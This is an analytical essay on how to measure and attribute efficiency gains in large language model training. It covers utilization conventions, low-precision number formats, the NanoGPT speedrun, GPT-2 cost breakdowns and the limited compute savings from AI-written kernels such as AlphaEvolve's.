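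*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384. To reach those figures, Meta used a new schedule for passing work between stages of the model, a modified communication library and a tool for predicting the speed of different ways to divide the job. Meta didn't publish what utilization would have been without these changes, so outsiders can't tell how much they helped. The slight trend in utilization that Epoch AI found could also result from systems work offsetting the efficiency lost when training on more GPUs.

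### Number formats

Chips multiply numbers with fewer bits faster. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that peak speed on the company's Blackwell chips is twice the BF16 peak in 8-bit formats and four or six times the BF16 peak in 4-bit formats, depending on the version of the chip. The report also describes the software work that training in 4 bits requires.

A 4-bit floating-point number can take only eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. NVFP4, NVIDIA's version, groups numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own scale factor. Even so, training breaks down if every linear layer (the layers that multiply by large matrices of parameters) uses the format. NVIDIA's researchers therefore:

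- kept about 15% of these layers in a longer format
- spread out extreme values before rounding
- scaled the parameters so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded values
- rounded gradients, the numbers that guide each parameter's adjustment, randomly up or down so that errors average out

Removing any one of these made training worse. With all of them, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens had a final prediction error about 1.5% higher than an FP8 version's, and the two scored almost the same on a standard knowledge test (62.58% and 62.62%).

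Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) write in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* that there is "still no definitive solution" to this problem. Their improved recipe brought a 30-billion-parameter model to within 0.81% of the error of BF16 training after a trillion tokens. But when they used NVFP4 in every linear layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, training broke down after 300 billion tokens.

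The share of the higher peak that a developer gets also depends on software. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reports that FP8 raised throughput by 34 to 40% for 8-billion-parameter models and 15 to 18% for 1.5-billion-parameter ones, far less than the doubling in peak speed. Larger models gain more because they spend more of their running time on matrix multiplication. On the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025) reports a recipe that was 16% faster than BF16 in the largest configuration and up to 21% faster than an earlier FP8 recipe. The earlier recipe therefore seems to have been no faster than BF16, despite FP8's higher peak.

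Suppose the thousand chips from the earlier example, running at 40% of their BF16 peak, switch to FP8 and become 35% faster with no loss of quality. The model needs the same number of operations as before. An analyst can still record the gain in four ways, depending on which peak goes into the calculation and whether the analyst counts FLOP or infers it from chip-hours:

| Method | Peak FLOP/s | Utilization | Algorithmic efficiency | Total |
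|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count FLOP; use the BF16 peak for both runs | 1x | 1.35x (40% to 54%) | 1x | 1.35x |
| Count FLOP; use each format's own peak | 2x | 0.675x (40% to 27%) | 1x | 1.35x |
| Infer FLOP from chip-hours, the BF16 peak and an assumed 40% | 1x | 1x | 1.35x | 1.35x |
| Infer FLOP from chip-hours, each format's own peak and an assumed 40% | 2x | 1x | 0.675x | 1.35x |

Every row gives the correct total but divides it differently among hardware, engineering and the learning algorithm. Using each format's own peak credits hardware with a 2x gain and shows the engineering that made FP8 work as an apparent loss. In the last row, the learning algorithm appears to have become a third worse, although it did not change. An analyst who combines the 2x for hardware from one row with the 1.35x for utilization from another will overstate the total as 2.7x.

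Changing the number format can also cause a real change in algorithmic efficiency. If the FP4 model ends with a slightly higher error, the developer needs extra training FLOP to make up the difference, which is a loss of algorithmic efficiency. The rows above don't include this loss because the example assumes equal quality.

Published MFU figures follow different conventions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* makes its convention clear by labeling its figures "BF16 MFU". *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that FP8 improved MFU by 15% for the trillion-parameter Ling-1T. This gain must be measured against a fixed peak, because MFU measured against the FP8 peak would rise only if throughput more than doubled. The code printed in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) stores one 16-bit peak for each chip, so anyone who reused it for an FP8 run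 would record the speedup from FP8 as higher utilization. *LLMQ* (2025) accounts for the mix of formats and compares the shortest achievable time with the actual time.

Some reports omit details needed to interpret their throughput figures. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) says that its largest model trained in FP8 at 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU and describes this as high utilization, but gives neither the GPU model nor its peak throughput. If the GPUs were H100s, the figure is 39% of the BF16 peak or 20% of the FP8 peak. Llama 3 had reached 400 trillion in BF16 on half as many GPUs. FP8 may still have helped a lot, since Llama 4 used a larger cluster and a different architecture that is probably harder to run efficiently, but these two figures aren't enough to tell.

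*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a similar case. A developer buys chips that support a shorter format, and its staff then make the format work, which cuts prices by a factor of 1.3. The staff can fairly claim the 1.3x because the developer would have kept the old format without their work. The chip designers can claim it too, because the old chips gained little from the shorter format. The whole gain depends on both contributions, so no single division of the credit is correct. Multiplying the two claims gives 1.69x, which overstates the gain however one divides the credit.

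### Gains that make a run feasible

A speed-up is the time a task takes with the old software divided by the time it takes with the new software, so it can't be calculated for tasks that the old software could not do. Memory-saving kernels often matter most for those tasks.

Attention is the clearest example. Standard attention calculates a score for every pair of tokens in a text and stores the scores in a table. At two bytes per score, the table takes about 8 megabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens. For 131,072 tokens it takes 34 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, and each of the many attention heads in a layer needs its own table. FlashAttention avoids storing the full table, which made much longer texts practical, but a test on short texts would show only a moderate speed-up.

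Multi-query attention saves memory by letting attention heads share some of their stored data. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes experiments on a 165-million-parameter model that measured how many times as much compute the model would need to reach the same error without each improvement. Multi-query attention scored about 1x for training, meaning no gain. Researchers had also seen little benefit in 2019, because they tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare. As models grew, memory ran short, and developers adopted it for large models such as Google's PaLM.

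In the same experiments, FlashAttention and two changes to the model's design together produced a gain of about 3.5x, and Josephson counts all three as algorithmic advances. However, FlashAttention does not reduce the FLOP that the model's mathematics requires, so it can contribute to such a gain only if compute is measured in time.

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) can fall when engineers make a harder run possible, so a lower MFU doesn't necessarily mean the software got worse. For the last part of Llama 3's training, Meta increased the sequence length from 8,192 tokens to 131,072. It made this practical by splitting each sequence across 16 GPUs, and MFU fell from 41% to 38%.

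Published estimates count the benefit of such work as better algorithms or as more training FLOP. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats long-context techniques as probably very important but gives no figure for them. A single figure may not exist, because the gain depends heavily on text length and model size.

### Change over time or the counterfactual

Much of the disagreement about the size of systems gains comes from people using different baselines. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* distinguishes between asking how utilization changed from year to year as the hardware changed and asking how much worse the results would have been on the same hardware without the systems work.

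The author guesses that, on fixed hardware, optimization could yield a 20x gain over a hasty first version and a 3x gain over a version that engineers have already improved for many months. A commenter objected to the 20x figure in an earlier draft, arguing that the utilization of large published runs had varied by less than a factor of two over six years. Both could be right, because utilization could have stayed steady as clusters grew even if new software performed much better on the larger clusters than the old software would have.

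In the example where utilization goes from 60% to 40% and back, the two baselines divide the same growth differently:

- change over time: 2x from chips × 1x from utilization = 2x
- counterfactual: 1.33x from chips with the old software × 1.5x from the repair = 2x

Measuring change over time is better for explaining how total compute grew. It uses quantities that developers can observe, and the factors multiply to the right total without a counterfactual. Its weakness is that a factor of 1 doesn't show whether engineers did nothing or worked all year, so a forecaster could make the serious mistake of concluding that the work doesn't matter. If the cluster doubled five times and each doubling cut utilization by a third that engineers didn't recover, utilization would end at about 8%, and useful compute would have grown 4-fold instead of 32-fold.

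The counterfactual comparison is better for valuing research effort, whether by people or AI systems, because it measures what the effort changed. But the result depends on what one assumes would have happened without that effort. A developer without good engineers would be unlikely to run 2,048 GPUs for months on settings that waste a third of them. It would copy a public library or buy fewer chips, so a comparison with the worst available software exaggerates what the engineers achieved.

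Counterfactual gains on growing clusters are also poor evidence about how far software can improve on a fixed stock of chips. Five repairs that each gain 1.5x can multiply to 7.6x without utilization exceeding 100%, because each round of growth creates a new loss to repair. If the developer stops adding chips, the new losses stop too, and at 60% utilization engineers can gain at most another 1.67x without changing the number format.

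### Rules for counting each gain once

An analyst can avoid most double counting by following a few rules.

1. Fix the hardware. Compare the old and new software on the same type and number of chips with the same network. If the cluster has grown, run the old software on the new cluster for a short time. Fernandez and colleagues needed only 60 training steps for each measurement, and they discarded the first 10. The analyst can then use either baseline, but must take both the chip factor and the software factor from the same one.

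2. State the number format and the peak speed used to calculate MFU. Better still, also report tokens per second per chip, which doesn't depend on any peak. A short test can establish the speed of a new format but not its effect on quality. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of their NVFP4 recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better early on.

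3. Report feasibility separately. For a kernel that saves memory, give the longest text or largest model that the same chips can train before and after the change, alongside the speed-up on a task that both versions can do.

4. Report FLOP and chip-hours separately. For two runs that reach the same performance on the same hardware:

systems gain = (old chip-hours ÷ new chip-hours) ÷ (old FLOP ÷ new FLOP)

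In the FP8 example, chip-hours fall from 720,000 to about 533,000 while the training FLOP stays at 1.03e24, so the whole 1.35x is a systems gain. If a better algorithm had cut FLOP and chip-hours by the same proportion, the formula would give a systems gain of 1x, meaning no gain.

Chip-hours alone can't show whether a training run used fewer FLOP or performed each operation faster. Josephson notes that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, while that of Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on more powerful chips. He credits DeepSeek's memory-saving attention, its use of shorter number formats, and a design that runs only part of the model on each token. Running only part of the model reduces FLOP, while shorter formats mainly make each operation faster. The 11-fold difference in GPU-hours includes both effects, and an analyst would need the FLOP of each run to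 begin to separate them.

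## How large have systems gains been?

Judging by reported MFU, systems work has made large training runs about twice as efficient since GPT-3 in 2020, and most of that gain came by 2022. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that has made training one small model 31 times faster, systems work seems to account for a factor of only about 1.1. Estimates of the gain since 2019 range from about 2x to 26x, largely because some analysts count the move to shorter number formats as software and others count it as hardware. A developer that trains at 40% MFU today can gain at most another 2.5x without changing number formats.

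### Utilization in large training runs

A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collected MFU figures published since 2019 and concluded that they vary by less than a factor of two. The table adds GPT-3 to the commenter's list.

| Training run | Chips | MFU | Format of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | one V100 | 30% | not given in the comment |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 10,000 V100s | about 20% (reconstructed) | 16-bit |
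| PaLM, 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% | not given in the comment |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | up to 16,000 H100s | 38–43% | BF16 |
| MegaScale, 2024 | about 12,000 GPUs | 55% | not given in the comment |
| Llama 4, 2025 | 32,000 H100s | 39% | BF16, although Meta trained in FP8 |

The commenter says an AI model wrote most of the comment, with many corrections by hand, so the figures are worth checking. Meta's paper confirms the Llama 3.1 entry. If the chips were H100s, the Llama 4 entry follows from the speed Meta published.

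The highest utilization figure on the commenter's list is 1.8 times the lowest, Megatron-LM's 30%. But that 30% was measured on a single chip, with no network delays, so it is a poor starting point for a history of large runs. GPT-3 is a better one. Its training took 3.14e23 FLOP, and outside estimates put it on 10,000 V100 chips for 14.8 days. At 125 trillion FLOP/s each in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips could have performed 1.6e24 FLOP in that time, so the MFU was about 20%. Including GPT-3 raises the ratio of highest to lowest to 2.8, and adding the 2026 Beam model, which averaged 18% over its whole run, raises it to about 3.

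The claim of less than 2x is wrong for published runs in general but about right for the trend since 2022. PaLM reached 46% utilization that year, and some later runs in the table are higher and some lower. Utilization now seems to vary more between developers at any one time than it changes over time. The true spread is probably wider, since developers with poor utilization have little reason to publish it.

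In training, GPT-3 got about 24.5 trillion useful FLOP/s from each V100, while Llama 3.1 got about 400 trillion from each H100, roughly 16 times as many. Faster chips account for a factor of 7.9 and higher MFU for a factor of 2.1. The comparison leaves out the work engineers did to keep utilization steady.

Even the 2.1x gain can disappear, depending on which number format is used to calculate peak throughput. Llama 4's MFU is about 20% when measured against the FP8 peak, the same as GPT-3's in its own format, so estimating a trend requires using one convention throughout.

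### The NanoGPT speedrun

Systems gains are hard to measure in large training runs, which happen once, on hardware that keeps changing, and whose developers rarely publish what they tried. The NanoGPT speedrun avoids these problems. Entrants train a language model on eight H100s until its loss on unseen text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, falls to 3.28, and the fastest run holds the record. The model may use about 124 million parameters per token, like the smallest version of GPT-2, but entrants can change nearly everything else about the training. Because the hardware and target are fixed and only time is scored, a faster kernel counts as much as a better learning algorithm that saves the same amount of time.

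The speedrun started from code by Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes, and by mid-2025 the record stood near 3 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists what entrants had added by then, including a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters), extra connections between layers, a more efficient way of combining updates from the eight GPUs, and an output layer that calculates in FP8. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, which turns 19 of the records into tasks for AI agents, describes the changes as ranging from algorithmic advances to optimizations for the hardware.

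METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counted 82 records and a total speed-up of 33x by April 2026. An earlier METR analysis covers the first 77 records, from May 2024 to March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, or 31x. Its author used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to sort the records by how hard each idea would have been to find:

| Depth | What it means | Example |
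|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimizer (record 3), which the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used |
| Deep | A novel idea, or a non-obvious use of one from another area | Giving each layer extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens (record 62) |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Increasing the batch size in three stages (record 46) |
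| Shallow | Using a library or adjusting a setting | Upgrading PyTorch to version 2.5.0 (record 7) |

Shallow and moderate records together made training about 21 times faster, while deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed only about another 1.5x. Some of the shallow records depend on hard work done elsewhere. Record 12 gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool that produces efficient kernels for different patterns of attention. The tool is sophisticated, but the entrant mostly had to adopt it.

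METR also sorted the records by where the idea came from. Ideas that entrants imported unchanged account for 6.7x, adapted ideas for 3.0x, and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6x, which multiply to roughly the full 31x. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The big early gains therefore came mostly from what researchers already knew. Four records credit AI agents alongside people.

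The classification by layer is the most relevant to systems gains. Changes to the model's architecture dominated at first, and attention and parallelization came next. Later records have included more work on optimizers and kernels. From record 19 onward, entrants cut the time by 57%, but METR found that no single record contributed more than 8%. So kernel work became more common after most of the speed-up had happened.

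### How much of the speedrun was systems work?

The layer where a change is made doesn't fully determine the kind of gain, because a change to attention can reduce the arithmetic, speed it up, or do both. Gundlach took a more direct approach in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. He had two AI systems, Claude and Codex, estimate the tokens and FLOP used in each record-setting run. Dividing the fall in time by the fall in FLOP, as in the earlier formula for systems gains, leaves the gain from everything else. He found that this non-FLOP gain was about 1.1x over the whole contest. If the total gain was METR's 31x, entrants reduced the FLOP about 28-fold and performed the remaining FLOP about 10% faster.

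The figure is low partly because Karpathy's code already had fused kernels and FlashAttention, so entrants began after the easiest systems gains had been made. According to Gundlach, Karpathy's copy of the smallest GPT-2 needed just under 10 billion tokens. If the 45-minute run used about that many, it took roughly 7.4e18 FLOP by the six-times rule. Eight H100s could perform 2.1e19 FLOP in that time in BF16, so the starting MFU was about 35%, and even perfect kernels would have made the run less than three times faster.

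The 1.1x figure may not capture all the systems work, though. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that one PyTorch upgrade made the speedrun 9% faster. That upgrade doesn't change the model's arithmetic, and it accounts for nearly all of the 1.1x by itself. If 1.1x were the total, the FP8 output layer, the better communication and the later kernels would together have contributed almost nothing, which is hard to believe because each helped set a record.

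The most likely explanation is that other changes lowered utilization and systems work made up for the loss. Suppose a training step takes 10 milliseconds, of which the chips spend 9 calculating and 1 waiting. Halving the arithmetic shortens the step only to 5.5 milliseconds, because the waiting hasn't changed. After a 28-fold cut in arithmetic, waiting would take up most of the step unless someone reduced it too. Similarly, letting each token attend only to nearby tokens reduces the FLOP, but an ordinary kernel may still calculate the unwanted pairs and then discard them. The run gets faster only with a kernel that skips those pairs, such as FlexAttention, yet Gundlach's method counts the whole gain as a reduction in FLOP.

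So 1.1x is best read as the net change in utilization. It is a poor estimate of how much slower the latest record would be with 2024 kernels.

The estimate is also sensitive to error: if the AI systems misjudged the fall in FLOP by 20%, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.9x to 1.3x. Gundlach found a larger gap between time and FLOP in a second contest with a 350-million-parameter model, but that contest's first record gives no FLOP or token count, so he had to start from a later one. A contest on a single machine also leaves out the work of keeping thousands of chips busy over a network, which is much of the systems work in large runs.

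Despite these doubts, there is strong evidence that most of the 31x total gain came from FLOP reductions. Given the starting MFU, systems improvements could have given a net gain of at most 3x in BF16.

### GPT-2 from 2019 to 2024

If systems gains were small after 2024 because the code was already good, the larger ones should have come earlier. Gundlach looked for them in the cost of training GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's run in 2019 would have cost about $43,000 to $50,000, and Karpathy reproduced the model in 2024 for $672. Gundlach divided the fall in cost by the gain from cheaper hardware and by the reduction in FLOP, which he put at about 3x because Karpathy used better data and avoided repeating it. What remains is the systems gain:

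$50,000 ÷ $672 ÷ 11 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.25

Gundlach calculated an 11-fold improvement in peak FLOP per dollar by comparing a Google TPU v3 device with an H100. The TPU device has a peak of 420 trillion FLOP/s and costs $8 an hour, while the H100 has a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s and costs $3.44 an hour.

That H100 figure is too high for this purpose. It is the doubled peak from NVIDIA's specification sheet, which assumes that half of each matrix is zeros. The peak for ordinary training is 989 trillion. With that figure, hardware improved by only 5.5x, and the systems gain doubles:

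$50,000 ÷ $672 ÷ 5.5 ÷ 3 ≈ 4.5

Starting from $43,000 gives 3.9 instead.

The same data also give MFU figures, whose plausibility is easier to judge. OpenAI used 32 TPU v3 devices for a week, enough for 8.1e21 FLOP at peak. Karpathy says the training covered 100 billion tokens, which needs about 9e20 FLOP, so the MFU was about 11%. At $3.44 an hour, Karpathy's $672 paid for about 195 hours on an H100, or 7e20 FLOP at the ordinary peak. He trained on just under 30 billion tokens, which needs about 2.7e20 FLOP, so his MFU was 39%, which is normal for well-optimized code on H100s. Using 1,979 trillion FLOP/s as the peak would make it about 19%, which seems low for a project so focused on speed.

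MFU therefore rose about 3.5x between the two runs. This estimate is a little lower than 4.5x because it uses the lower cost for 2019 and unrounded token counts.

The main uncertainty is how many times OpenAI passed over its data, which it never published. The 100 billion tokens correspond to about 10 passes. Gundlach rejected 20 passes because that implied a systems gain below 1x, which he called nonsensical, but that result came from using the inflated H100 peak. With the ordinary peak, 20 passes give a reasonable gain of about 2x. Gundlach also warned that prices and the number of passes could be off by a factor of four, so the gain might be negligible or fairly large. The corrected figure is subject to the same uncertainty, so 2x to 4.5x is a fairer summary than any single number.

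One commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gave a reason to expect gains at the low end. FlashAttention makes attention about three times faster, but most of the rest of a transformer is large matrix multiplication, which chips already did well in 2019. If attention took 30% of the running time, tripling its speed would speed up the whole run by only 1.25x. The commenter added that TPUs are known for high utilization, but conceded that OpenAI's run might have been very inefficient. An MFU of 11% would be consistent with that.

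### Whitfill's 707x

Parker Whitfill, the economist who also criticised the 8-month halving time, gives a much larger figure. According to METR, he estimates that training GPT-2 on fixed hardware has become 707 times faster since 2019. METR also says that he and Gundlach both put the improvement in FLOP efficiency at about 1.6x to 1.7x a year, which compounds to between 27x and 41x over seven years. Dividing 707 by that range leaves a speedup of between 17x and 26x from everything other than FLOP efficiency.

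The range fits Gundlach's account of Whitfill's work, in which non-FLOP gains were substantial but smaller than FLOP gains. It is also close to the 20x that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests for the gain over a hasty first version on the same hardware.

Most of this gain must have come before the speedrun. If the 707x includes the speedrun's 31x, training got about 23 times faster between OpenAI's original code and Karpathy's 2024 version. Gundlach's rate of 1.61x a year compounds to 28x over seven years, which is about the speedrun's FLOP gain and leaves almost none for 2019 to 2024. That makes sense because Karpathy was trying to reproduce GPT-2 rather than improve on it. Nearly all of the 23x would then be systems gains, compared with Gundlach's corrected 4.5x for about the same years.

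Much of the gap between Whitfill's and Gundlach's estimates probably comes from how they treat number formats. Whitfill's 707x includes throughput gains such as the move to BF16. This move counts as a software improvement because the hardware is fixed at an H100, on which both the old and new code could use BF16. Chips perform many more operations per second in BF16 than in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so this change alone could account for a several-fold gain. Gundlach instead divides by the improvement in peak speed, and both of his peaks are for 16-bit arithmetic, so his hardware factor already includes the benefit of chips that multiply quickly in 16 bits.

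Gundlach and Whitfill also treat hardware differently. Gundlach compares what OpenAI got from 2019 chips with what Karpathy got from 2024 chips, while Whitfill holds the hardware fixed. Code written for older chips usually uses a new one badly, because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory speed, and a comparison on the new chip counts that mismatch as room for better software. If the latest code runs at 40% of an H100's BF16 peak, a gap of 17x to 26x means the old code would reach only about 2% of that peak. That is plausible for 32-bit code without fused kernels, but nobody trained GPT-2 that way in 2019.

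METR sets the 707x beside a figure of about 75x from Gundlach, but the two aren't directly comparable. The 75x appears to be $50,000 divided by $672. If so, it includes savings from cheaper hardware, applies to the largest GPT-2 model and stops in 2024.

Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Someone who measures hardware growth by the 16-bit peak should use Gundlach's approach, because adding Whitfill's systems gain would count the number format twice. For 2019 to 2024, this double counting would imply a cost reduction of about 250x (5.5x from hardware, 3x from FLOP and at least 15x from systems), but the cost actually fell 74x. Whitfill's approach suits someone who wants to know how much software can gain on chips already in place.

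The source of the gains also matters for forecasts. METR mentions a 700x efficiency improvement since GPT-2, presumably Whitfill's, and finds it reassuring about how many efficiencies remain to be found. If 17x to 26x of that came from moving to BF16 and raising utilization from about 2% to about 40%, that part can't happen again, and the remaining 27x to 41x from FLOP reductions is better evidence about future progress.

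### The split of nanochat's 600x

Karpathy's nanochat extends the comparison to 2026. Karpathy says he can beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests with 3.04 hours of training on eight H100s, at a cost of about $73, roughly 600 times less than in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that this breaks down into 6x from hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from systems work and 8x from data. The hardware factor holds up well, since the method that gave 5.5x above gives 6.3x at the $3 per H100-hour that Karpathy paid.

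The systems factor is harder to check, but it must be consistent with the MFU. If OpenAI's 2019 run had an MFU of 11%, a 2.5x gain means nanochat trains at about 28% of the BF16 peak. Karpathy's earlier reproduction reached 39%, and nanochat would probably do at least as well. At 40%, the systems gain would be 3.6x, and algorithms and data together would account for about 26x rather than 40x.

Number formats also complicate the measurement of systems gains. A copy of nanochat's documentation hosted by Mintlify describes an FP8 option that makes each training step slightly worse but much faster. Karpathy ranks versions of nanochat by the time they need to beat GPT-2, so the trade can be worthwhile. An analyst who counts FLOP would see the slight loss but not the speedup.

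The split between algorithms and data is the weakest part of this estimate. Many of nanochat's improvements came from the speedrun, where FLOP fell about 28-fold with the data held constant. If that whole gain carried over to nanochat, hardware and algorithms would explain about 176x of the 600x, leaving 3.4x for data and systems combined. The guess of 5x for algorithms implies that most of the speedrun's gains don't carry over to a larger model with a different target. Gundlach found similar gains at 1.5 billion parameters, which is evidence against this, but he also suspects that some speedrun tricks work only for that contest.

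The table puts the decompositions side by side.

| Comparison | Total | Hardware | FLOP needed | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun, 2024–2026, in time | 31x | fixed | 28x | 1.1x |
| GPT-2 XL, 2019–2024, in cost (Gundlach) | 74x | 11x | 3x | 2.25x |
| The same with the ordinary H100 peak | 74x | 5.5x | 3x | 4.5x |
| GPT-2, 2019–2026, in time (Whitfill, as METR cites him) | 707x | fixed | 27–41x | 17–26x, including BF16 |
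| nanochat, 2019–2026, in cost (a guess) | 600x | 6x | 40x (5x algorithms, 8x data) | 2.5x |

Excluding the row that includes the move to BF16, the systems gains range from 1.1x to 4.5x. The reduction in FLOP is larger than the systems gain in every row except GPT-2 XL once the H100 peak is corrected, where the reduction is only 3x.

### How much room is left

Because MFU can't exceed 100%, better systems work can speed up a training run at 40% MFU by at most 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5x. In practice the limit is about 2x, since H100s usually reach only 80 to 85% of their claimed peak. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic progress doubles effective compute about every 8 months, which is nearly 3x a year. A perfect set of kernels would be worth slightly less than one year of that progress, and a developer could make that gain only once.

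A shorter number format raises the limit on further gains. A run at 40% of an H100's BF16 peak is at 20% of its FP8 peak, so it could in principle become 5x faster. On Blackwell chips with a 4-bit peak four times the BF16 peak, a run at 40% of the BF16 peak could become 10x faster. But developers can't yet do all of the arithmetic in 4 bits. NVIDIA kept about 15% of the linear layers in a longer format. If those layers do 15% of the arithmetic, the peak for the whole model rises by only about 2.8x, which lowers the limit from 10x to about 7x. Real gains have been much smaller, with FP8 adding 15 to 40% to throughput in the tests described earlier. Formats also can't keep getting shorter, because a number needs at least one bit.

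New chips raise the absolute limit, since a faster chip does more useful work at the same MFU. Most analysts will count that as hardware progress. MFU also tends to be lower on new chips at first, which gives engineers more efficiency to recover but doesn't make the old chips any better.

Developers can also raise utilization by changing the model, for example by replacing an operation that spends most of its time waiting for memory with one that suits the chip. If the new design also needs fewer FLOP for the same result, that part of the gain is algorithmic progress and is not limited by the 100% ceiling on utilization.

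The 2.5x limit also applies only to work that already runs at 40% utilization. Other work can have much more room to improve. The Beam run averaged 18%, which leaves room for a 5.6x gain. Gundlach points to major utilization problems in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them, and generating text one token at a time uses far less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than ordinary training does. If a developer spent half its chip-hours on training at 40% and half on reinforcement learning at 10%, perfect utilization would raise output from the second half by 10x, four times the limit implied by the headline MFU.

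## How much compute does an AI-written kernel save?

An AI-written kernel saves far less compute than its reported speed-up would suggest. In the best-documented case, an AI system sped up one kernel used in training Google's Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Much larger figures, such as the 52x that Anthropic reported in 2026, come from starting code that left a lot of room for improvement. Agents gained much less on code that experts had already optimized. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, the best agents gained 1 to 1.5%.

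### Amdahl's law

A kernel takes up only part of a training run, so a faster kernel shortens only that part. Suppose the kernel takes a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast. Compared with its former time, the run now takes:

new time = 1 − p + p/s

This is Amdahl's law. The same chips can now do 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s) times as much work in the time the run used to take, and that ratio is the compute multiplier. The table gives the multiplier for kernels that take up a small, a medium and a large share of the run.

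| Share of the run (p) | Kernel 1.23x as fast | 2x as fast | 10x as fast | Kernel takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01x | 1.03x | 1.05x | 1.05x |
| 30% | 1.06x | 1.18x | 1.37x | 1.43x |
| 80% | 1.18x | 1.67x | 3.6x | 5x |

For a kernel with a 5% share, going from 2x to 10x is worth only about another 2%.

The kernel's share has to be measured in elapsed time in the real run rather than in FLOP, because a kernel that mostly waits on memory can take a lot of time while doing little arithmetic. If a chip calculates while it exchanges data with other chips, and the exchange takes longer than the calculation, a faster kernel doesn't shorten the run and the multiplier is 1x. A faster kernel also takes up less of the run, so the same speed-up saves less the second time.

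### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

Google DeepMind's paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent of the same name. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the agent builds on the versions that score well.

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to improve how tile sizes are chosen for matrix multiplication. To multiply large matrices, a chip splits them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. Engineers either run a search for every new shape, which interrupts research, or write a general rule by hand, which takes a lot of expertise. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. It timed candidate rules on real TPUs, using half of a collection of matrix shapes from the kernel's users. The researchers kept the other half for testing.

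*AlphaEvolve* reports that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. Google has put it into production. Rearranging Amdahl's law gives the kernel's share of the run:

p = fraction of the run's time saved ÷ fraction of the kernel's time saved

If "23% faster" means 1.23 times as much work per second, the kernel's own time fell by 18.7%, and p is 1 ÷ 18.7, or about 5.3%. If it means that the kernel's time fell by 23%, p is about 4.3%. Any saving between 0.5% and 1.5% rounds to 1%, so p could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. Presumably many of Gemini's matrix multiplications run through other kernels, since matrix multiplication makes up most of a transformer's arithmetic and this kernel's share is only about 5%.

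The compute multiplier is therefore 1.01x, and even a kernel that took no time would have given only about 1.05x. On the thousand-chip cluster in the earlier example, a 1% saving is 7,200 of 720,000 chip-hours, and it would raise utilization from 40% to 40.4%. AlphaEvolve changed only how the software splits up the multiplication, so this is a pure systems gain that a FLOP count would miss. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, algorithmic progress delivers a 1% gain in about four days.

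The agent also cut the work of tuning the kernel from several months of engineering to days of automated experiments, according to the paper. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the engineering time at weeks. The labour saved could matter more than the 1%, because engineers can now tune kernels that were never worth months of their time.

Google reported other savings, but they apply to different totals:

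- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's whole fleet, which would otherwise sit stranded on machines that had run out of either memory or processor capacity. The fleet does much more than train AI, so adding this 0.7% to Gemini's 1% would make no sense.
- AlphaEvolve made a FlashAttention kernel 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster, for a model that Google serves to users on GPUs. The paper doesn't give attention's share of the serving time. If it were 30%, the kernel's gain would be worth about 1.08x, for serving that model only.
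- A simpler circuit for an upcoming TPU removed unnecessary bits. Google's ordinary chip-design tools caught the same simplification independently, so the counterfactual saving was probably zero.

### How the starting code changes the result

The speed-up s in Amdahl's law depends on what the new kernel replaces. *JAXBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write kernels for TPUs, measures speed-ups over code from XLA, Google's standard compiler. On eight important kernels, the best agent averaged 1.60x, while hand-tuned versions of the same kernels from a public library averaged 2.08x. The agent's kernels would therefore save less compute, or none, in a system that already used the hand-tuned versions.

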